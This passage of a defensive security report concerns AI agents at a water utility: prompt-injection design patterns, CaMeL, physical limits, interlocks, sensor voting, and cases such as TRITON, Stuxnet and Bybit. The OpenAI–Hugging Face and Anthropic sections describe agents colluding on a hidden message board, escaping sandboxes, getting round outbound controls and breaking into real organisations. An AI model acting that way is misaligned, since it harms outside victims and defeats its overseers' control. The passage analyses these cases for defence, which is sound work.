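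The same problem can arise when an organisation reviews its safeguards one at a time. In *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, Raftari (2026) argues that controls that each look acceptable alone can together leave a path to higher privileges and the internet. He recommends mapping everything an agent could reach by combining its tools, credentials and connections. In a workshop reported in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), 30 experts similarly thought that oversight must cover the whole sequence of an agent's actions as well as its final output.

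Tracking cumulative effects catches only the effects that somebody chose to add up, and an intruder will look for one that nobody thought of. If the totals reset at midnight, a patient intruder can make a small change every day, so it is safer to measure from the last state a person approved. The gate must store the totals, because an intruder may be able to edit the agent's memory. On an unusually busy day, legitimate work will reach the limits too, and people will have to review it.

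### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

The measures so far limit the damage a misled agent can do. Designers can also build the agent so that planted text is less likely to mislead it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can meet this standard, so they describe six design patterns for more limited agents.

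| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. | Nothing, if it appears only in the results | The agent cannot respond to what it finds. |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data. | Change the content of a planned action, such as the text of an email | No step can depend on an earlier result. |
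| Map-reduce | Separate models without tools each read one document and return a restricted answer, such as yes or no. | Get its own document misjudged | The task must split into independent parts. |
| Dual model | One model has tools but never sees untrusted text. Another reads the text but has no tools. | Corrupt the values that the second model extracts | The model in charge cannot read the evidence. |
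| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and passes untrusted text to models without tools. | Corrupt the data in the program | The model must foresee the whole task. |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer. | Influence the first action, if it was in the request | The answer may miss details of the request. |

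The map-reduce pattern could help the defence agent read logs. If a separate model judged each entry, text planted in one entry could not affect the verdict on another. But in Pandey and Bhujang's tests the attacker planted text in every attack entry, and under this pattern that text could still get its own entry labelled harmless.

#### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, combines the dual-model and code patterns with a check on where data may go. Suppose an operator at the utility asks an agent to send the pump-fault report to the contractor who emailed that morning. Following the description in *CaMeLoT* (2026), the system would work like this:

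1. A planning model sees only the operator's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds the email, extracts the contractor's address and sends the report there.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. If the email contains planted instructions, the worst they can do is make this address wrong.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it. The address carries a label showing that it came from an outsider's email, and the report carries a label restricting it to staff and approved contractors.
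4. Before the report goes out, the interpreter compares these labels with the utility's policy. If the address does not belong to a permitted reader, the interpreter blocks the message.

The labels follow the data through every later step. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), an address that a quarantined model takes from an untrusted email still counts as untrusted after the program puts it into a new message. Without these labels, an agent using the dual-model pattern could follow its original plan and still send the report to the attacker.

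Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks in which attackers plant instructions. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the planted instructions. A loss of seven percentage points is acceptable for an office assistant, though these results come from a benchmark in which the user's request usually determines the steps in advance.

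CaMeL also requires someone to write policies for each use. *Evolution Under Fire* left it out of one comparison because its interpreter and specially written policies could not be adapted to that benchmark without replacing the core of the defence. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that companies still lack a machine-checked proof of CaMeL's guarantee, and that the time a program takes to run could reveal confidential data.

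#### What these designs do not prevent

CaMeL protects the plan, but false data can still determine which part of it runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, calls this branch steering. For example, staged alarms could make the defence agent follow the branch that isolates a healthy machine, even though its program runs exactly as written. CaMeL therefore works well against planted instructions but poorly against the staged alarms and falsified sensors that matter most in a compromised network.

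These designs also suit the utility's operations agent better than its defence agent. The operations agent does a few predictable things, so its designers could fix its possible actions in advance. Each step of the defence agent's investigations depends on what the last one revealed, so a fixed plan would remove much of that agent's value. The utility could let one agent investigate freely with read-only access and give the power to isolate machines to a separate agent that chooses from a fixed list of actions. The second agent would receive only a machine's name and a category of threat, which leaves little room for planted instructions, although the name could still be wrong.

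### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, is the best-documented case so far of agents getting past the digital limits placed on them, though it involved no outside intruder.

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of its usual safeguards turned off. The agents ran in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. But they all used the same internal service to install software packages, and OpenAI had given them shared credentials for it. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026).

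| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents in training leave one another notes in the package service, and some reach the internet. | An internal team sees both kinds of activity at about the end of this period. |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator access to the package service. | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
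| 4–7 July | Heavy activity makes the service fail. | Staff find the compromise, cancel the agents' credentials and tighten access. Tests resume on 7 July. |
| 8–10 July | Agents start a new message board, reach the internet again and find exposed Hugging Face credentials. | OpenAI's outbound controls refuse one agent, which then gets round them. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and announces it on 16 July. |
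| 19–21 July | Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. | An alert on 19 July starts an investigation. OpenAI makes the connection the next day and announces it on 21 July. |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. The counts are approximate because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI, worked from incomplete records and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

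OpenAI found that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events and no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. According to Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to relate to the tests. The damage was therefore small compared with the access the agents gained.

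Because of the eight-day delay, OpenAI's alert came three days after the victim's public announcement. Its monitoring had worked better in June, when it raised an alert within about a day of the agents gaining administrator access, but staff took much longer to understand what the agents were doing. An internal team had seen agents on the internet more than six weeks before the break-in, but OpenAI says the significance of the agents' messages was not apparent to the leaders who handled the response in early July. Staff repaired the package service and restarted the tests without knowing that agents had been using the service to cooperate.

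#### Instructed and enforced boundaries

OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline, but its systems did not fully enforce this. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could all write to a shared service that did. Many agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. One described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and weighed that against reaching its goal. Raftari argues that a written limit does not constrain an agent until somebody implements it as identities, network routes and permissions.

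Instructions still have some effect. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the incident, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's public products. The experiments do not separate the effect of the instructions from that of the software. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so even rare lapses could have produced several attackers.

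The incident shows how the assumption behind the bound on harm can fail. The agents took control of the package service, which was part of the barrier between them and the internet. OpenAI has since required two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk work and added controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits. The utility should likewise put its rate limits and its firewalls under different administrators, so that an intruder who takes over the policy gate still cannot leave the segment.

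OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked. They had no general aim of harming Hugging Face. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Raftari concludes that an agent needs a permitted way to report that it cannot finish. The utility could therefore let its defence agent close an incident as "unresolved" and pass it to a person.

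### Anthropic's disclosures

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The tests ran in an environment belonging to Irregular, a company that runs security evaluations. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so Claude did not have to defeat any barrier.

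In the most serious incident, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and nobody discovered it until July. The two victims that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything. Raftari, citing Reuters, reports that in September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which dated from January and which the company found only when it examined sessions left out of the July review.

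The false statement about internet access made matters worse by giving the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. One model reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, then concluded that it was in a simulation. Another identified its target as real and carried on. Only the newest of the three stopped after identifying its target as real, and it had already broken in. Google's Gemini also entered three organisations' systems during tests that Irregular ran in May 2026, according to press reports that Raftari cites. Google said the model stopped each time, but only after gaining access.

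Anthropic acknowledged in August that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to confirm before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims about the environment. The utility could run a similar check each time it starts an agent. A small program on the agent's machine would try to contact an outside address and a computer in another network segment, and the agent would start only if both attempts failed.

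## Physical limits that hold when the control network is compromised

Policy gates, network segments and rate caps all depend on software, so an intruder who takes over the machines that run it can remove them. Physical limits still hold after such a takeover. For example, an intruder with every password at the utility cannot make a small pump deliver more than its motor and piston allow. Physical limits are most useful for the operations agent, because engineers can calculate the worst that the equipment it controls could do.

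### Working back from the worst outcome

In 2016, Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, began developing consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering (CCE), a method for finding such limits. Its researchers had spent years closing security flaws in energy systems and concluded that nobody could close them all, according to the laboratory's article *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025). Engineers using CCE therefore assume that a skilled and determined attacker will get into the network, and look for engineering changes that limit the damage.

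*CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) assumes that the attacker already has access and every credential, understands the process, and can obtain any equipment or expertise the attack needs. This is a harsher assumption than the ordinary assume-breach rule, which gives the intruder only some access. The paper also focuses on how much harm an attack would do and gives little weight to its likelihood. That is sensible against a group like Volt Typhoon, because defenders can only infer its intentions.

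The method has four phases. In the first, a team of engineers and security staff decides how much harm would be intolerable to the organisation, such as an outage that costs more than a million dollars to repair. The team then lists events that would do that much harm, including ones that have resulted from accidents or natural disasters elsewhere, and keeps only those that someone could cause through computers.

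The team scores the remaining events on six criteria: the area affected, the duration, how widely the attacked technology is used, the owner's confidence in the restored system, safety and cost. Each criterion gets 0, 1, 3 or 5 points, which the team multiplies by a weight from 1 to 3. Freeman and colleagues score a real accident at a power plant as an example. A power interruption shut down the control system, two oil pumps failed to start, and a steam turbine ran without lubrication until it was badly damaged. The repairs cost $12 million and the owner lost $30 million in income. With their example weights, the accident scores 38 of a possible 70 points, or 54 per cent.

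Adding the points can rank a deadly event too low. Suppose a chlorine overdose at the utility kills several customers but lasts less than a day and affects one district. It might get the full 5 points for safety, 3 each for cost and confidence, and 1 for each of the other criteria. With the same weights, it scores 28 points, or 40 per cent, and ranks below a damaged turbine that hurt nobody. Even if the weight for safety is raised from 2 to its maximum of 3, the overdose scores 44 per cent and the turbine 52. The utility should put any event that could kill people on its list of priorities, whatever its total score.

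In the second phase, the team maps everything the chosen event depends on, including suppliers and maintenance contractors, and looks for "unverified trust", where one part of the system relies on another without checking it. For the overdose, this might include a controller that accepts whatever the flow meter reports, or a supplier's remote connection to the dosing pump. The finished map would be very useful to an attacker, so the laboratory advises organisations to decide how to protect it before collecting the information. The utility should also keep the map out of its agents' memory and documentation.

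In the third phase, the team writes a complete attack plan from the intruder's point of view. The plan sets out which device the intruder would have to reach, what commands to send and when, and what information or equipment to obtain beforehand, which might include the pump's manual and a copy of the controller's program. The team records where each of these is kept and who has access to it, because an attempt to obtain one may be an early warning of an attack.

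In the fourth phase, the team tries to make the event impossible to cause through computers. The laboratory calls a change that achieves this a "protection", and calls anything that only helps people detect an attack, respond to it or recover a "mitigation". A protection is preferable, but the team must check that it doesn't create a new danger.

According to Oberhaus, the laboratory has run more than 35 training and security projects with utilities and military sites. In one, a gas company with thousands of miles of pipeline narrowed its concern to a few compressor stations and digital devices. He also calls an early trial with Florida Power and Light a success. The article gives no measurements, and it comes from the organisation that invented the method. No statistics are needed to show that a device that physically prevents an overdose would help, but nobody has shown how reliably a team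 using CCE finds all the worst events.

### Hardwired interlocks

An interlock stops a machine when conditions become dangerous. A hardwired interlock connects a sensor to the machine through an electrical circuit with no computer in it. Freeman and colleagues give the example of a storage tank filled by a computer-controlled pump. They add a float switch that cuts the pump's power when the liquid gets too high, even if the computer is still commanding the pump to run.

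Engineers usually wire such a switch so that the pump runs only while current flows through the switch. A cut wire then also stops the pump. The switch must have no network connection or remotely adjustable settings, which some modern "smart" relays have.

Someone at the pump can bypass the switch with a short piece of wire, and maintenance staff sometimes do this and forget to remove the wire. The switch can also stick. If it fails on average once in 50 years and staff test it once a year, it will be out of order about 1 per cent of the time, because a failure goes unnoticed for six months on average. Monthly tests reduce that to less than 0.1 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but they show why an interlock needs regular testing even though it contains no software.

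### Sizing the dosing pump

The utility can also choose equipment that is too small to do serious harm. For chlorine dosing, the highest possible concentration in the treated water is:

*highest dose = pump's maximum rate × strength of the solution ÷ water flow*

Suppose the pump can deliver at most 10 litres an hour of a solution that contains 100 grams of chlorine per litre. It can add no more than 1,000 grams of chlorine an hour. If at least 100 cubic metres (100,000 litres) of water pass the pump each hour, the dose cannot exceed 10 milligrams per litre. This limit holds whether the agent makes a mistake, follows planted instructions or is not running because an intruder has taken over the controller.

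All the figures here are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the water flow:

| Water flow (cubic metres an hour) | Highest possible dose (milligrams per litre) |
|---|---|
| 400 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 10 |
| 20 | 50 |
| 0 | No fixed limit, because chlorine collects in the pipe |

An intruder could therefore break the limit without touching the dosing pump, by slowing the main water pumps or closing a valve. The minimum flow needs its own hardwired switch, because the same intruder could delete a controller rule that stops dosing at low flow, or falsify the flow reading it uses. The switch could be a paddle in the water pipe that keeps the dosing pump's power circuit closed only while at least 100 cubic metres of water an hour are passing.

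The other two numbers need physical protection too. The pump's construction has to set its maximum rate, because an intruder may be able to change a speed limit stored in an electronic motor drive. Freeman and colleagues report that the security researcher Reid Wightman found many drives that let users on the network rewrite the setting that keeps a motor from running at speeds where it vibrates dangerously. The strength of the solution depends on the supplier. If a delivery contains 150 grams per litre instead of 100, the limit rises to 15 milligrams, so staff should test each delivery.

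A dose of 10 milligrams per litre is still too high. The American limit for chlorine in drinking water is 4, measured as a yearly average. A smaller pump won't work if the utility sometimes needs 2.5 milligrams per litre at a flow of 400 cubic metres an hour, because that takes the full 10 litres an hour. At a quarter of that flow, the same pump can produce four times the dose. One solution is to install two smaller pumps and wire the second so that it runs only at high flow.

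Limiting the supply of chlorine gives further protection. If the pump draws from a 50-litre container that staff refill by hand, an intruder can release at most 5 kilograms of chlorine before the next refill. Mixed evenly into 1,000 cubic metres of stored water, that adds 5 milligrams per litre.

None of these measures prevents too low a dose. An intruder can turn the pump off, or reduce the water flow until the flow switch stops it. Customers could then receive water that still contains harmful microbes. The utility could add a small pump, outside the agent's control, that supplies a basic dose whenever water is flowing. The utility also needs an independent alarm for low chlorine, and staff who can close the outlet of the storage tank by hand.

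### The Oldsmar incident

The best-known report of an attempted chemical overdose through a computer came from Oldsmar, Florida. In February 2021, the county sheriff announced that an intruder had used remote-access software to enter the water plant's control system. An operator saw the cursor moving on his screen and the setting for sodium hydroxide, which makes water less acidic, rise from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. He changed it back at once. The sheriff said that the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers and that other checks would have detected the change.

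In 2023, the former city manager of Oldsmar said the incident had probably been an employee's mistake. The FBI said its investigation could not confirm that a targeted intrusion caused it. This does not rule out an intruder, but it means Oldsmar is not a proven attack.

The uncertainty matters for estimates of how often attackers try to poison water, but not much for the design of a plant. The setting on the screen could change the dose only within the pump's physical capacity. A pump that supplies 100 parts per million at a tenth of its capacity can supply no more than 1,000 at the same water flow, whatever number somebody enters. That limit works equally well against an intruder, a careless employee and a misled AI agent.

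### Run-time assurance

A pump's size sets a fixed limit, but the safe action often depends on current conditions. Run-time assurance lets a complex controller run the process until it nears a set boundary, when a simple controller takes over. The computer scientist Lui Sha described an influential version, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. Engineers cannot prove how a large AI model will behave in every situation, but they may be able to prove that a few dozen lines of ordinary code will keep a tank within its limits. They then need to verify only those lines and the equally simple switching code.

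The US Air Force uses a related system on its F-16 fighters, with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot does not react, the system pulls it up. The Air Force credits the system with saving several pilots.

The takeover has to happen while the simple controller can still prevent harm:

*boundary = safety limit − fastest possible rise × time needed to take over*

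Suppose the utility wants to keep the chlorine in its storage tank below 4 milligrams per litre. The tank holds 1,000 cubic metres of well-mixed water. At full power, the dosing pump adds 1,000 grams of chlorine an hour, so the concentration in a full tank can rise by at most 1 milligram per litre an hour. If the sensor and the switch together take 30 minutes to respond, the simple controller must take over at 3.5 milligrams per litre. When the tank is half full, the concentration can rise twice as fast, so the controller must take over at 3 milligrams per litre.

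With a pump ten times as large, the concentration in the full tank could rise by 5 milligrams per litre in those 30 minutes. The water could then go from no chlorine to above the limit before the takeover was complete, so no boundary would work. Run-time assurance therefore depends on equipment that acts slowly enough for the simple controller to take over before the limit is passed.

The simple controller needs its own sensor and its own connection to the pump. If it relies on the same falsified chlorine reading as the agent, it won't detect that the process is nearing the boundary. The agent must also be unable to move the boundary or take back control. Either action should require a person at the plant. An intruder may still deliberately push the process over the boundary to switch the agent off. The utility can accept this risk as long as the simple controller can run the plant adequately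 for days.

The approach is much harder to apply to the defence agent. Chlorine in a tank follows known physical laws, but there is no comparable formula for how fast a computer network can become unsafe, and no simple action that always makes it safe again.

### Voting among sensors

Interlocks and simple controllers depend on accurate measurements. One protection is to install several sensors and use the median reading. With 2*f* + 1 sensors, the median tolerates *f* false readings, so three sensors can tolerate one and five can tolerate two.

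This works because true readings are in the majority. Suppose the water contains about 1.5 milligrams of chlorine per litre and two uncompromised sensors read 1.5 and 1.6. If an intruder makes the third read 1.0, the median is 1.5, and if the intruder makes it read 50, the median is 1.6. With no more than *f* false readings, the median always falls between the lowest and highest true readings. The average can fall far outside that range, since a single reading of 50 would raise it to almost 18.

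The calculation assumes that an intruder has to defeat each sensor separately. Suppose each of three sensors has an independent 10 per cent chance of being under an intruder's control. The chance that at least two are compromised, which is enough to mislead the vote, is 2.8 per cent. But if all three share a flaw, and an intruder who can exploit it controls them all, the chance stays at 10 per cent and the two extra sensors don't make the attack any harder. Sensors of different makes can still share a weakness if their readings travel through the same network device or if the same contractor calibrates them from one laptop.

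Sensors that work on different principles and use separate wires would protect the utility better, and a hand-tested sample would add another check. The device that takes the median must also be out of the intruder's reach, or the intruder can change the result directly.

False data is harder to handle when several computers must agree than when sensors report to a single voting device. A false sensor can give that device only one reading at a time, but a compromised computer can send different messages to different partners. Suppose three controllers must agree whether to stop the dosing pump. Controller C reports to A that the flow is too low and to B that it is normal. When A and B exchange the reports they received, B's message says that C reported normal flow. A cannot determine whether C sent conflicting reports or B is misreporting what C sent.

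Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 computers to tolerate *f* liars in this situation, so one liar requires four computers and two require seven. Digital signatures, which would stop B from misreporting C's message, can reduce the number, but only if messages always arrive on time, and an intruder may be able to delay them. The utility can avoid the problem by taking the median in one well-protected device beside the pump, though that device then becomes a single point of failure. If it spreads the decision over several networked controllers instead, it needs at least four to tolerate one liar.

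### Safety controllers and TRITON

Large industrial plants often have a separate safety controller, with its own sensors and valves, that does nothing except shut the process down when it becomes dangerous. It can handle conditions too complicated for a float switch, such as a particular combination of temperature and pressure. Unlike a float switch, it is a computer, so an intruder may be able to reprogram it.

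In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia reached the workstation that engineers used to program the plant's Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric. They used malware, which the security company FireEye named TRITON, to send new code to the controllers the same way an engineer would. The controllers had a physical key switch that could block new programs, but staff had left it in the position that allowed programming.

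Each controller contained three processors that checked one another's output. That design protects against a random fault in one processor, but gives little protection when an intruder can load the same malicious code into all three. In this case, a check between the processors failed and the controllers shut the plant down, which led investigators to the malware. The intruders probably did not intend the shutdown. FireEye thought they were developing the ability to cause physical damage, but they never used it, so their final aim remains uncertain.

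With the safety controllers disabled, an intruder who also controlled the ordinary system could have caused an explosion or a release of toxic gas, with no automatic shutdown to prevent it. Separate safety controllers are still worth having, because the intruders had to break into a second system and write specialised code for it. But the case shows that a separate controller also needs a barrier that software cannot remove. The utility should leave the controller's key switch in the locked position, store the key elsewhere, and have an alarm sound whenever somebody turns the switch. For the few events that could kill people, it should also have a mechanical or hardwired device as a backup to the safety controller.

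### Guidance on AI and zero trust in OT

Neither of the utility's AI agents should be able to program or replace a safety controller. On 3 December 2025, nine cyber agencies from seven countries, led by CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They warn that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Their main reason is reliability, since a model can produce a plausible but false answer. They also note that developers usually build some randomness into these models, so the same input may produce different outputs.

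For other decisions, the advice is less strict. CISA and ASD's ACSC tell operators to limit AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop, because a problem can grow before anyone notices it. They recommend sending data out of the OT network for analysis, so the AI doesn't need a permanent connection into it. Any process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, at thresholds operators set in advance. This is close to run-time assurance, though the agencies don't explain how to calculate a threshold. They also want staff to keep practising manual operation and to check the AI against other evidence, including what they can see, hear and feel at the machine.

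All of this advice is voluntary, and it leaves open what counts as a safety decision. Once the pump's size and the flow switch prevent a dangerous overdose, the utility could reasonably treat a small increase in chlorine dose as an ordinary operating decision. The case for treating reductions the same way is much weaker, because those devices don't guarantee enough chlorine to kill microbes. The agent could make small increases itself, while reductions below a set dose waited for an operator.

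CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (April 2026), written with four other US government departments and agencies, follows the assume-breach rule. Zero trust is the principle that a system should check every request for access and never trust a user or device because of its place on the network. The paper advises operators to separate safety systems from control systems, and to design each part of the network so that it can keep running its essential functions without the others. It also recommends a second proof of identity before anyone changes the program of a critical controller, and notes that many plants already use physical access for this. Requiring someone to stand at the controller would have made the TRITON attack much harder.

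Ordinary zero-trust measures can be dangerous in a plant. If an access system fails and locks out an operator during an emergency, nobody may be able to stop a pump. CISA therefore calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and suggests special accounts that staff use only in a crisis, that expire quickly and that are strictly audited. An intruder would want such an account, so a utility would do better to give its operators a hand switch beside the pump that works without any account.

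The guidance also covers what to do if defenders find an intruder on the safety network. CISA suggests that shutting down the plant may limit the harm to lost money, but an operator might keep the plant running if the intruder has reached only a disconnected engineering workstation. Shutting down suits a petrochemical plant better than a water utility, whose customers need water for drinking, sanitation and fighting fires. The utility could instead disconnect the controllers, set the pumps by hand and test the water every hour, if it has enough trained staff to continue until engineers restore the safety system.

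## Keeping reports and approvals trustworthy

Physical limits prevent only the outcomes that engineers foresaw, so people still have to decide whether to approve actions such as erasing a server, revoking an account or setting an unusual chlorine dose. A careful, well-meaning person who sees only reports from a compromised network can still approve something harmful.

### Stuxnet's falsified displays

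Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010, attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant used thousands of centrifuges, whose rotors spin extremely fast. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two separate attacks in the code, one on gas pressure and one on rotor speed.

The pressure attack closed valves so that gas flowed into the centrifuges but could not escape. The malware ran on the industrial controllers, between the sensors and the plant's own program. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then played them in a loop to the control-room screens and the automatic alarms while the pressure rose. Langner thinks the malware also changed the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that smaller controllers nearby treated any pressure as normal. Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5* confirms the replay in an early working version of the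 malware.

The speed attack followed in 2009. The malware raised the rotors' speed from the normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for 15 minutes. About a month later, it slowed them to 120 before speeding them up again. Langner says any speed display would have frozen at its last normal value, because the malware had suspended the program that updated it. But Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* of 2011 says the malware played back earlier speeds to the monitoring software. In both accounts, the operators would have seen a normal speed.

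A speed sensor with its own display and no connection to the infected controllers would have shown 84,600 rpm, a third above normal. At that speed the rotor wall would move at 443 metres per second, about the most the aluminium could withstand, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters*. A separate pressure gauge would have shown the gas building up. Langner adds that staff could have heard 164 centrifuges slow almost to a stop if they had taken off their ear protection.

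The dossier points out that even operators who noticed the attack could not have stopped the machines safely if the suspended program also handled emergency shutdowns.

Nobody outside Iran knows how much damage Stuxnet did. The institute's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* reports a major problem in at least 11 groups of centrifuges between November 2009 and late January 2010. But up to 10 per cent of the centrifuges failed in an ordinary year, so breakages alone did not suggest sabotage. Langner accepts that the problems may have had another cause.

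### The Bybit theft

In the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025, authorised staff signed the harmful transaction, unlike the operators at Natanz, who did not approve the sabotage.

Bybit kept the money in an account that required three people to sign each transfer. The signers reviewed transfers on a website run by Safe, which supplied the account's software. Attackers took over a Safe developer's computer and altered the website's code. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs what the altered code did. The code worked normally for everyone except Bybit. When a Bybit signer approved a routine transfer, it instead sent the signing device an instruction that gave the attackers control of the account. It then put the original details back, so the next signer also saw a routine transfer. The signatures were genuine,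 so the account's software accepted them, and the attackers took more than $1.4 billion.

Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said all the signers saw the correct address on the screen, according to Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security*. The signing devices could have revealed the swap, but Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that the signers did not check the full details there. Rivas and colleagues note that such devices often show data people cannot easily read. Requiring three signatures gave little extra protection because all three signers trusted the same falsified page.

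### A sound approval, step by step

Suppose the utility's operations agent wants to raise the chlorine dose above its approved range because the tank sensor reads 0.5 milligrams per litre. An intruder has made the sensor read half a milligram low, and the water actually contains 1.0. (These figures are illustrative.) A sound approval would work like this:

1. The request states the exact action and target: "Raise the dose at pump 2 from 1.0 to 1.6 milligrams per litre until 18:00." If it said only "correct the low chlorine", the approver would be authorising whatever dose the agent chose later.
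2. The approver gets evidence from a source the agent cannot write to. Here an operator tests a sample by hand and finds 1.0, so the approver refuses. Without this test, the approver would see the same false reading as the agent and would probably agree. If the test had found 0.5, the procedure would continue.
3. The approver reads the request in plain words on a separate device, and proves their identity with a physical key instead of a network password. This prevents an intruder in the office network from falsifying the display, or from using a stolen password to approve the request.
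4. The device signs the request. It first calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters even one character of the request. It then uses a secret key to produce a signature for that hash, which the policy gate can check but cannot forge. The signed request includes an expiry time and a number that the gate accepts only once. An intruder therefore cannot change 1.6 to 6.0 after the approval, or use the same approval again tomorrow.
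5. Just before acting, the gate compares the command it is about to run with the signed request, and refuses anything that differs. This prevents an agent from getting approval for one action and running another.

*ZeroGate* (2026) describes a strict form of this matching, in which a signed pass permits an agent to write one exact piece of data to one place. Even a smaller piece of data needs a new pass, so the agent at the utility would have to ask again if conditions changed and it wanted 1.5 instead of 1.6. Asking again is reasonable for chemical dosing, but it would be a nuisance for routine work.

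Approval systems can easily leave out the last step, which is checking that the agent carries out the approved plan. The prototype in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) ties each authorisation to one plan and rejects reused requests, but does not yet make this check. The Australian Signals Directorate warns of a related mistake, checking permissions only when a system starts, which lets an attacker later exploit an outdated "allow" decision. It recommends rechecking identity and permission for every request.

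Bybit had valid signatures but lacked some of the other steps. Rivas and colleagues think a service that checked each transaction against fixed rules before it ran might have stopped the theft. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends that signers calculate the transaction's hash on a separate secure computer and compare it with the one on the signing device. It also recommends a delay before money moves, to give staff time to react. Trail of Bits acknowledges that it inferred some of Bybit's practices from outside.

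A signature shows which key approved which action, but not whether the decision was sound. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes that agents also attach a mathematical proof that an action satisfies written rules. For the chlorine request, such a proof could show that a dose of 1.6 follows from the sensor reading and the utility's dosing formula. The dose would still be wrong, because the reading was false. The hand test is the only step in this example that detects the false reading.

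### Tamper-evident logs

If something goes wrong, investigators need to know what the agent requested, who approved it and what ran. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), a policy gate records all three for irreversible actions. An intruder like Volt Typhoon, which deletes logs, will try to remove or change those records.

An append-only log allows new entries but not changes or deletions. An intruder with administrator rights may be able to switch that protection off, so designers also chain the entries with hashes. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes such a log for agents' actions. Here is a three-entry example from a day when the approver skipped the hand test. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

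| Entry | Text | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00. Sensor reads 0.5. Operations agent requests a dose of 1.6. | None | 7c41 |
| 2 | 09:20. Shift manager approves a dose of 1.6 until 18:00. | 7c41 | b90e |
| 3 | 09:21. Policy gate sets the dose to 1.6. | b90e | 2fd8 |

Software calculates each entry's hash from its text and the previous entry's hash. Suppose an intruder edits the first entry so that the agent seems to have requested 1.2. The hash of that entry changes from 7c41 to, say, e35a, which no longer matches the 7c41 stored in the second entry. The intruder can replace the stored hash too, but this changes the second entry's hash, which then no longer matches the copy in the third.

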